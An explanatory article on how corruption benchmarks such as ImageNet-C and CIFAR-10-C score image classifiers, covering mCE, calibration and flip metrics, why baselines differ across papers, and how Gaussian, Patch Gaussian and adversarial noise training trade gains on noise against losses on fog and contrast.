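# Data augmentation, image corruptions and calibration: what the CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C evidence shows

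## How corruption benchmarks score a classifier

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "space shuttle". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled training pictures. Researchers measure the share of unseen test pictures that the network gets right. Robustness research relies heavily on the CIFAR and ImageNet datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation photographs, which usually serve as the test set.

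These test photographs are mostly clean, but everyday cameras also produce grainy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. The same networks do much worse on those, often without a matching fall in their confidence. A corruption is a change of this kind that alters an image's appearance but not what it shows, and that no adversary has chosen.

Data augmentation, the most common remedy, means training on altered copies of images. Software changes each picture at random before each training step, usually without changing its label, so the network learns to label many versions of the same frog as "frog". Standard augmentation uses only random left-right flips and crops. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) describe it as the de facto approach in computer vision in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. It is the baseline in nearly every comparison, and other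 methods are added to it. Flips and crops move the object around in the frame but add no grain, blur or haze, so a network trained with standard augmentation alone encounters these only if the training photographs happen to contain them.

### The test images

To measure what happens on degraded pictures, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that corrupt the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways. They called the result ImageNet-C. The corruptions fall into four families:

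- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (coloured specks, as from bit errors).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (stretching or squeezing small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". Where possible, the programs also vary the corruption from one image to the next, so each picture gets a different fog pattern, for example.

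CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruption programs as ImageNet-C to the CIFAR-10 test images, and CIFAR-100-C follows the same design. The small images take little compute to process, and researchers tested many methods on them first, but they may be a poor guide to larger photographs. An earlier version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warned that results on corrupted 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

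Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions. The benchmark should measure how well a classifier handles corruptions that were not in its training data, and training on the test corruptions would make a network look more robust than it is. They cite earlier work in which networks fine-tuned on one type of blur performed poorly on other blurs. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and ask anyone who trains on the test corruptions to say so. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

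Deciding which training transformations are too close to the test corruptions takes some judgement. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a method of training on blends of randomly transformed copies of an image, removed the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations from a borrowed set because they might overlap with the test. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) trained on Gaussian noise but left that corruption out of its overall score. Training on uniform noise satisfies the rule, even though it looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test, so obeying the rule does not guarantee that the test corruptions are unfamiliar. The C-bar test sets of 2021 address this weakness with corruptions selected to look unlike the original ones.

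### Average case and worst case

Corruption robustness is an average. Let $f$ be the classifier, $(x,y)$ an image and its correct label drawn from the distribution $D$, and $c$ a corruption drawn from a set $C$. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

the accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. An attacker may add a small change $\delta$ to the pixels, of size less than a budget $b$, and chooses it to make this particular classifier fail:

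$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Taken literally, this second formula uses the same $\delta$ for every image, whereas attackers normally tailor the change to each one. Ford and colleagues give a version that matches this practice. They write $E$ for the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong and $d(x,E)$ for the distance from a clean image $x$ to the nearest input in $E$. Adversarial robustness is then $\mathbb{P}(d(x,E)>\epsilon)$, the probability that no error lies within distance $\epsilon$ of the image.

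The average is much easier to measure than the worst case. To measure the average, a researcher runs the classifier on a fixed set of files and counts mistakes. The worst case requires a search around every image, and a search that finds no error may have been too weak. Ford and colleagues point out that an exact answer requires solving an NP-hard problem for each test image, and no efficient general method is known for such problems.

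In the definition, the probabilities over $C$ represent how often each corruption occurs in the world. The benchmark's average instead gives equal weight to the 15 corruptions and five severities. This is only a convention, since most photo collections contain much more JPEG compression than snow.

### Corruption error and mCE

Some corruptions are harder than others for every network. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore scale each one by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that gets 43.5% of clean ImageNet photographs wrong. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) is

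$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, and papers give both as percentages. Lower scores are better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, so a classifier that scores above 100 does worse than AlexNet on this measure.

The percentages invite a misreading. Take an invented benchmark with only two corruptions:

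| Invented error rates (%) | Severities 1 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, noise | 84, 87, 90, 93, 96 | 450 |
| New classifier, noise | 52, 62, 72, 82, 92 | 360 |
| AlexNet, brightness | 42, 46, 50, 54, 58 | 250 |
| New classifier, brightness | 27, 32, 37, 42, 47 | 185 |

The classifier's CE is 360/450, or 80, on noise and 185/250, or 74, on brightness. Its mCE is 77, so it makes, on average over the corruptions, 77% as many errors as AlexNet. Its actual error rate across the ten conditions is only 54.5%.

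AlexNet's error, averaged over severities, ranges from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise, with a mean of 78.9% over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became the usual test model, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 in 2019. Multiplying its corruption errors (CEs) by AlexNet's error rates converts them to an average error rate of about 61%. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) report both quantities for the blurs in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. On defocus blur, ResNet-50 has a CE of 75 and an error rate of 61%. Scaling by AlexNet's error also weights the corruptions unequally. One percentage point of error on brightness changes the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise, because AlexNet did better on brightness.

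A network can lower its mCE simply by becoming more accurate on all images, clean ones included. To separate that from robustness proper, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error at each severity:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}.$$

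The relative mCE is the average of the relative CE over the corruptions. Suppose that in the invented example AlexNet has a clean error of 40% and the new classifier 24%. The relative CE is 240/250, or 96, on noise and 65/50, or 130, on brightness, so the relative mCE is 113. The new classifier has a lower error than AlexNet in every condition, but on this average it loses more accuracy than AlexNet when the images degrade.

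In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Under corruption, AlexNet's error rose 35 points, from 43.5% to about 79%, and ResNet-50's rose 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, but its relative mCE was 105.0. This was not true of every design of the time. DenseNet-121, whose layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers, had a slightly worse clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6%) but a relative mCE of 92.8, and the large ResNeXt-101 reached 80.1.

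The relative measure is also flawed, because it divides by AlexNet's loss of accuracy, which can be small. JPEG compression lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only about 17 points and ResNet-50's by about 23, and this modest difference gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of 132.

Papers usually report results on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C as the plain error rate, averaged over corruptions and severities, without using AlexNet as a baseline. In the AugMix paper, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues find that four networks trained with standard augmentation misclassify an average of 29.0% of CIFAR-10-C images, against 5.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The 29.0% figure is not directly comparable to an mCE.

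### Calibration

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the highest is its confidence in its answer. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. When images are corrupted, calibration matters as much as accuracy, because users can set aside low-confidence answers but have no warning when a confident answer is wrong.

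Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. As Wen and colleagues set it out, the evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ the evaluator takes the share of correct answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and then computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

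For example, ten invented predictions can be sorted by confidence into five equal-width bins. Five predictions have confidences of 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, and three of them are right. They fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.90 and the accuracy is 0.60, a gap of 0.30. The other five have confidences of 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, and three of them are also right. In their bin, the average confidence is 0.50 and the accuracy is 0.60, a gap of 0.10 in the other direction. Each of these two bins holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20, or 20%. Without bins, the two gaps would partly cancel, and the measured error would be only 0.10, the difference between the overall confidence of 0.70 and the overall accuracy of 0.60.

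RMS calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the root afterwards:

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)^2}.$$

The RMS calibration error for the same ten predictions is √(0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.22. It gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does, and with identical bins it is never lower than the ECE. Papers also bin predictions differently. Wen and colleagues use 15 intervals of equal width in their calibration plots, while the AugMix paper puts 100 predictions into each bin, regardless of the interval's width. Calibration figures from the two papers are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same network.

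A classifier can score well on either measure without being accurate. One that guesses at random and spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes is nearly perfectly calibrated, as the AugMix paper notes, but useless, so calibration results only make sense alongside the error rate.

### Flip probability

A classifier may also change its answer when the picture has hardly changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-P and a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-P, to test for this. Each test image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the picture brightens step by step or slides sideways one pixel at a time. The ten perturbations are two kinds of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling.

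The flip probability is the share of frame pairs on which the predicted class differs. Let $k_i$ be the number of times that the prediction of classifier $f$ changes from one frame to the next in sequence $i$. A sequence of $n$ frames has $n-1$ neighbouring pairs, so for $m$ such sequences

$$\mathrm{FP}^{f}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

If the prediction changes three times in a sequence of 31 frames, the flip probability for that sequence is 3/30, or 10%. Noisy frames have no natural order in time, so each one is compared with the clean first frame instead. The flip rate is the flip probability divided by AlexNet's, just as the corruption error is the error rate divided by AlexNet's. When the object changes scale, the prediction of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changes between 15.6% of adjacent frame pairs. AlexNet's changes between 23.5%, so ResNet-18 has a flip rate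 of 66%. The mean over the ten perturbations is the mean flip rate (mFR). Papers that use CIFAR-10-P usually skip the division and report the mean flip probability. None of these formulas uses the correct label, so a network that gives every frame the same wrong label has a flip probability of zero.

### Why scores from different papers do not line up

The AugMix paper compares its method with a ResNet-50 trained with standard augmentation. That network has the same clean error as Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50, 23.9%, but its mCE is 80.6, compared with 76.7 for theirs. By the conversion used above, these mCEs correspond to average errors under corruption of about 64% and 61%.

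A difference of about four points between two papers' baselines is enough to distort a comparison. AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 in its own paper, a reduction of 12.2. *The Many Faces of Robustness* lists AugMix at 65.3 against a baseline of 76.7, a reduction of 11.4. The method looks about equally good within each paper. But comparing the later paper's 65.3 with the earlier paper's baseline of 80.6 would give a reduction of 15.3, and the opposite pairing would give 8.3.

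| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE, Hendrycks and Dietterich | ResNet-50 CE, AugMix paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 79 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 80 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 82 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 82 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 90 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 84 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 80 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 86 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 81 |
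| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 75 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 65 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 79 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 91 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 77 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 80 |

The best clue to the cause is in the supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness*, where Hendrycks and colleagues report that they trained a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6 and a ResNet-152 with 74.0 "with a different codebase". Their main table lists 76.7 and 69.3 for the same two designs. Both scores are about four to five points higher with the different codebase, so an unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation. The cause is something systematic in the code, but the supplement does not show whether it is the training schedule, the image preprocessing, the scoring or another part of the codebase.

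The most plausible explanation for the gap is a difference in training recipe. AugMix trains its baseline from scratch, with a learning rate scaled to the batch size and a five-epoch warm-up, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their ResNet-50 as pre-trained. The pattern in the table also fits this explanation. The two networks agree within two points on all three noises but differ by eight or nine on snow, fog, brightness and contrast, which mostly change the overall tone of a picture. Two recipes could easily produce networks with equal clean accuracy but different tolerance for such shifts. This remains a conjecture until someone varies the recipe and holds everything else fixed.

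Preprocessing can also change scores. A common pipeline, which *RobustART* (2021) follows, uses the Pillow software library to decode each image and resize it to 256 by 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 by 224. *MLModelScope* (2020) reports that leaving out the central crop changes ImageNet accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5 percentage points. The two baselines have the same clean error, which would probably differ if only one of them had left out the crop.

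Subtler differences are harder to rule out. *SysNoise* (2023) reports a drop in accuracy when the software that decodes images differs between training and testing. Resizing tools can also produce different results when they nominally use the same method. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), nearest-neighbour resizing turned one synthetic six-by-six image completely black with Pillow and completely white with OpenCV, another common library. The differences are much smaller for real photographs, and these results do not show how much of the gap between 76.7 and 80.6 comes from resizing.

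JPEG storage has the largest measured effect, though it is unlikely to explain this gap. Hendrycks and Dietterich released the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues took an Inception v3 network trained with Gaussian noise and tested it on Gaussian noise of severity 5. It classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the released files. Averaged over all severities, training on noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by about 27 points in memory (from 40.3% to 67.5%), but by only about 4 points on the released files (from 36.6% to 40.3%).

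*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found no significant loss of accuracy on otherwise clean photographs as JPEG quality fell from 100 to 20. Compression seems to reduce accuracy when it alters noise that a network has learned to ignore. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) scores corruptions applied in memory separately from those saved to disk. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its images are stored as uncompressed arrays.

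If one ResNet-50 baseline had used the files and the other had not, their noise scores should differ noticeably. Ford and colleagues found that using the files changed accuracy on noise by three to four points even for an ordinarily trained Inception v3. The two ResNet-50 baselines have nearly the same noise scores, and the one with the worse mCE does slightly better on noise, the opposite of what a difference in files would predict.

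Papers do not always average over the same corruptions. The CIFAR-10-C table of Ford and colleagues has the usual 15 columns, but includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. *SwordBench* (2026) uses ImageNet-C and counts 19 corruptions by including the four extras. It runs its main tasks on Gaussian and shot noise alone and omits severity 5 on the ground that the object is often no longer recognisable. These choices suit its purpose, but the 2019 tables contain no score comparable to one from such a selection.

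## Training on noise: gains on noise and blur, losses on fog and contrast

A network that has learned to handle one distortion often still fails on others. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) measured this for blur in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*. They took VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, and trained it for three more passes through the data on different mixtures of sharp and blurred pictures. They simulated defocus with a disc-shaped blur, subject motion with a straight streak, and camera shake with a random curved path. They reported top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five most probable.

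| Test images (top-5 accuracy, %) | No blur in training | Sharp and strong defocus | Strong defocus only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.0 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 79.6 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Training on camera shake helped with every blur, perhaps because the random paths produce both compact smears and nearly straight streaks. Training on defocus helped with camera shake but lowered performance on horizontal motion by almost three points. The network trained on defocus alone lost most of its ability to classify sharp photographs. Keeping sharp images in the training set prevented this but lowered performance on defocus by half a point.

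Transfer between two kinds of noise can fail completely. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes. The network beat human observers on uniform noise when it was trained on that noise, but its accuracy was at chance, about 6%, when it was trained instead on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. The training noise was extreme, however, with up to 95% of the pixels replaced, and milder noise transferred better in later experiments.

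### Gaussian augmentation

Gaussian augmentation adds an independent random number to every pixel. Ford and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on noise and many blurs but lowered it on fog and contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) set out to explain why in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. For each training batch, they drew a standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ uniformly between 0 and a maximum $\sigma$. They then added an independent draw from a normal distribution with that standard deviation to every pixel in the batch, and clipped the result to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The maximum was 0.1 for CIFAR-10, on which they trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 (a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual width), and 0.4 for ImageNet, on which they trained a ResNet-50.

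The table gives their accuracies, averaged over the five severities, for a network trained with standard augmentation and for the same network trained with noise added. They applied the ImageNet corruptions in memory, which was possible for 12 of the 15.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, with noise | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
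| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | – | – |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | 36.6 | 36.5 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| JPEG | 80.1 | 90.8 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
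| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

Average accuracy over the corruptions rose from 77.3% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 50.9% to 57.4% on ImageNet. Nearly all of this gain came from the three noise corruptions in each set. Without them, the averages rose only from 80.6% to 81.4% and from 53.5% to 53.7%, because losses on fog and contrast canceled most of the gains elsewhere. Among the blur corruptions, accuracy rose substantially on glass blur but rose only slightly or fell on the others.

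The mCE shows the damage more clearly. Yin and colleagues compute it on CIFAR-10-C with their own standard network as the baseline instead of AlexNet, and training on noise lowered it only from 100 to 98.3. The standard network misclassifies only 10% of foggy images, so a rise to 28% gives a corruption error of 280 on fog, which offsets large improvements on noise.

### Coarse and fine patterns

The explanation is that corruptions change patterns at different scales. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.8 and 0.6, their average, 0.7, is the coarse part of this two-pixel image, and half their difference, 0.1, is the fine part. Adding and subtracting the two parts gives back the pixels. A haze that adds 0.1 to both pixels changes only the coarse part, while a blur that replaces both with 0.7 removes only the fine part. Independent noise disturbs both parts equally on average, but a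 disturbance of 0.1 is small next to the coarse part and as large as the whole fine part.

The Fourier transform does the same for an entire image, expressing it as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own direction and frequency. Low-frequency patterns have a few broad stripes and capture coarse structure, such as a bright sky above a dark field. High-frequency patterns have many narrow stripes and capture detail such as fur or gravel. A pattern's energy is the square of its strength. In natural photographs, most of the energy is at low frequencies.

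Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies each corruption affects by subtracting the clean CIFAR-10 images from their corrupted versions and averaging the spectrum of the difference. Gaussian noise has the same energy at all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Many of the blurs mostly remove or alter high frequencies. Fog and contrast act mainly on low frequencies. Contrast does so because lowering it moves every pixel a fixed fraction of the way towards the image's mean brightness, so the change is a scaled copy of the image minus its mean and has the same concentration of energy at low frequencies.

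Fine patterns in clean photographs help a network predict the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures containing only high frequencies, in which a person could barely see anything, and accuracy still exceeded 50%. Noise added during training hides these fine patterns, so the network learns to rely on the coarse ones that survive. This makes it more accurate on corruptions that disturb or remove fine detail, but less accurate on those that change coarse patterns, such as fog and low contrast.

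### Testing the Fourier account

A Fourier heat map shows how sensitive a network is to each frequency. To make one, Yin and colleagues took a single wave pattern $U_{i,j}$, scaled to have length one, and added it to a test image $X$:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $v$ sets the strength and $r$ is a random sign. They perturbed each colour channel independently. Each point on the map represents one pattern, and its colour shows the error rate on images altered with that pattern. The lowest frequencies are at the centre and the highest at the edges. On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 test images and $v=4$, which typically changes a pixel by about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, they used the whole validation set and $v=15.7$, or about 0.07 per pixel, and plotted only the central 63 by 63 square of frequencies.

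With standard augmentation, the networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies, but it also shrank the small robust area at the centre of the map. On CIFAR-10, this loss was slight but distinct.

In a second test, the researchers filtered Gaussian noise to keep only a band of low or high frequencies, then rescaled it so that its total strength was always the same. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the network trained on noise. On high-frequency noise, the network trained on noise did far better.

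For the third test, they reduced each CIFAR-10-C corruption $C$ to one number, the share of its energy at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2},$$

where $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. They averaged this share over all images and severities and plotted it against the change in accuracy relative to the standard network. For Gaussian augmentation, the fitted line runs from losses on low-frequency corruptions to gains on high-frequency ones. Adversarial training, which uses worst-case alterations in place of random noise, gave a similar trend. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations, improved nearly every corruption.

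The plot also includes a network trained only on low-frequency versions of the images. Its results are strong evidence for the account because it never trained on noise. Filtering out the fine patterns was enough to lower accuracy on fog from 90.0% to 81.9% and on contrast from 82.3% to 69.2%, while accuracy on glass blur rose from 56.8% to 87.7%. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues also trained a network on images without their coarsest patterns. Its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, but fell from 44.9% to 39.8% on Gaussian noise.

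### Training on noise that resembles fog

Training on low-frequency noise can lower accuracy on fog, which suggests that robustness does not depend only on frequency. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise" made of random wave patterns, with the strength of each matched to the typical strength of the fog corruption at that frequency. Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at severity 5. Yet the network's heat map showed that it had become more robust to individual low-frequency patterns.

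Their hypothesis is that a network can learn to ignore fine patterns but has little else to use if noise makes the coarse ones unreliable. This fits the finding that accuracy drops much faster when a filter removes low frequencies, which carry the coarse patterns, than when it removes high ones. Another possible reason is that the noise matched fog only in its average energy at each frequency. Real haze lightens a scene and reduces its contrast, whereas random noise darkens as often as it lightens, so the two can have the same spectrum and still look quite different.

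A corruption's frequency also doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses. Brightness changes are low-frequency too, but on CIFAR-10 Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy on brightness by only 2.5 points, about the same as on clean images. The Fourier account therefore explains well why training on noise hurts accuracy on fog and contrast, but it is little help in choosing what to train on instead.

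Training on a wider variety of corruptions worked better. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Yin and colleagues trained on all the corruptions they could generate except one, at a matching severity, and tested on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast and from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog. Training on the benchmark's corruptions breaks its rule, so these results don't count as benchmark scores, but they show that training on corruptions need not reduce accuracy on fog.

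### Patch Gaussian

Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, tried to make networks robust to noise without making them discard fine patterns. Their method, Patch Gaussian, adds Gaussian noise only inside a square patch at a random position. The patch comes from Cutout, which blanks out a random square of the image. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, Cutout tended to raise clean accuracy but did not make networks more robust to noise, while adding noise to the whole image made them more robust but tended to lower clean accuracy. Patch Gaussian approaches ordinary Gaussian augmentation when the patch is very large, and approaches Cutout when the noise is very strong, because the noise wipes out everything in the patch.

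They tuned the patch size and noise strength on Gaussian noise alone, choosing the most noise-robust network that still reached a minimum clean accuracy. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this gave patches up to 250 pixels across (the images are 224 pixels across) and a maximum $\sigma$ of 1.0. For noise over the whole image, the same procedure gave a maximum $\sigma$ of only 0.1.

On the released ImageNet-C files, the mCE fell from 75.3 with standard augmentation to 73.9 with Gaussian noise and 71.4 with Patch Gaussian. Gaussian noise raised the corruption error from 58.9 to 59.7 on fog and from 74.8 to 75.4 on contrast, while Patch Gaussian lowered it to 56.6 on fog and 71.4 on contrast. Patch Gaussian reduced the error on every corruption except brightness, where it rose from 58.2 to 59.2. Clean accuracy fell from 76.4% with standard augmentation to 75.6% with Gaussian noise and 76.0% with Patch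 Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian raised the clean accuracy of a Wide ResNet from 96.2% to 96.6%.

As with Ford and colleagues' network, the gain on noise is much smaller when measured on the compressed files. Patch Gaussian cut the error on shot noise by 42% when the corruption was applied in memory, but by only 12% on the released files.

Heat maps of the network's first layer support the idea behind the method. Strong Gaussian augmentation made the first layer nearly insensitive to high frequencies. The Patch Gaussian network's first layer still responded to them, yet its predictions were more robust to high-frequency noise than a standard network's. On images that contained only high frequencies, the Patch Gaussian network was about as accurate as the standard one, while the network trained on full-image noise did much worse. Presumably, the clean area outside the patch keeps fine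 patterns useful during training.

The strength of the training noise also matters, as a comparison of the two 2019 papers shows. Both trained a ResNet-50 with noise over the whole image and tested it on corruptions applied in memory. With a maximum $\sigma$ of 0.1, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues cut the error on Gaussian noise by 38% relative to their standard network, while the errors on fog and contrast rose by 7% and 5%. With a maximum of 0.4, the accuracies reported by Yin and colleagues correspond to a 45% cut in error on Gaussian noise and rises of 23% on fog and 16% on contrast, again relative to their own standard network. The stronger noise reduced the error on Gaussian noise only slightly more but raised the error on fog much more, although other details of training may also have differed.

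### Adversarial noise training

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better results from plain Gaussian noise. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images were clean. On corruptions other than the three noise types, a single fixed noise strength worked better than a mixture of strengths, with the best value near $\sigma=0.5$. Average accuracy on these corruptions rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, whereas the corresponding average of Yin and colleagues hardly changed.

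They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise that a second network designs to be as harmful as possible. In this method, adversarial noise training (ANT), the second network is a generator. It takes random numbers as input and outputs a noise value for each pixel. Its layers look at one pixel at a time, so the noise at each pixel is independent of its neighbours. With $f_\theta$ as the classifier, $p_\phi$ as the generator's noise distribution and $\mathcal L$ as the usual training loss, the two networks play against each other:

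$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\mathcal L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon.$$

The generator changes $\phi$ to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier changes $\theta$ to lower it. The fixed size $\epsilon$ keeps the noise about as strong as Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$. ANT searches for a harmful noise distribution to apply to all images, whereas ordinary adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each image.

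Half of each batch stays clean, 30% receives noise from the current generator and 20% receives noise from earlier versions of it, so that the classifier stays robust to the earlier noise too. Without the earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%. The researchers also restart the generator from scratch several times per pass through the data, because it can otherwise keep producing one kind of noise. In a variant, one generator layer operates on patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which produces small clumps of noise that look somewhat like snow.

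| ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | Standard | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | ANT | ANT, 3 by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2 | 49.4 | 51.1 | 50.4 |
| Without the three noises | 42.3 | 47.1 | 47.7 | 47.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 65 | 65 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 47 | 44 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 37 | 36 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 43 | 42 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 36 | 39 |
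| Fog | 46 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 43 | 41 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| JPEG | 53 | 62 | 62 | 61 |

Outside the noise corruptions, ANT scores only 0.6 points higher than training with well-tuned Gaussian noise, so most of the benefit comes from tuning the noise. Some of these networks trained on a test corruption, and Rusak and colleagues flag those networks' overall scores. Their network trained on speckle noise, which the rules allow only for tuning, reached 46.4% overall and lost nothing on fog or contrast.

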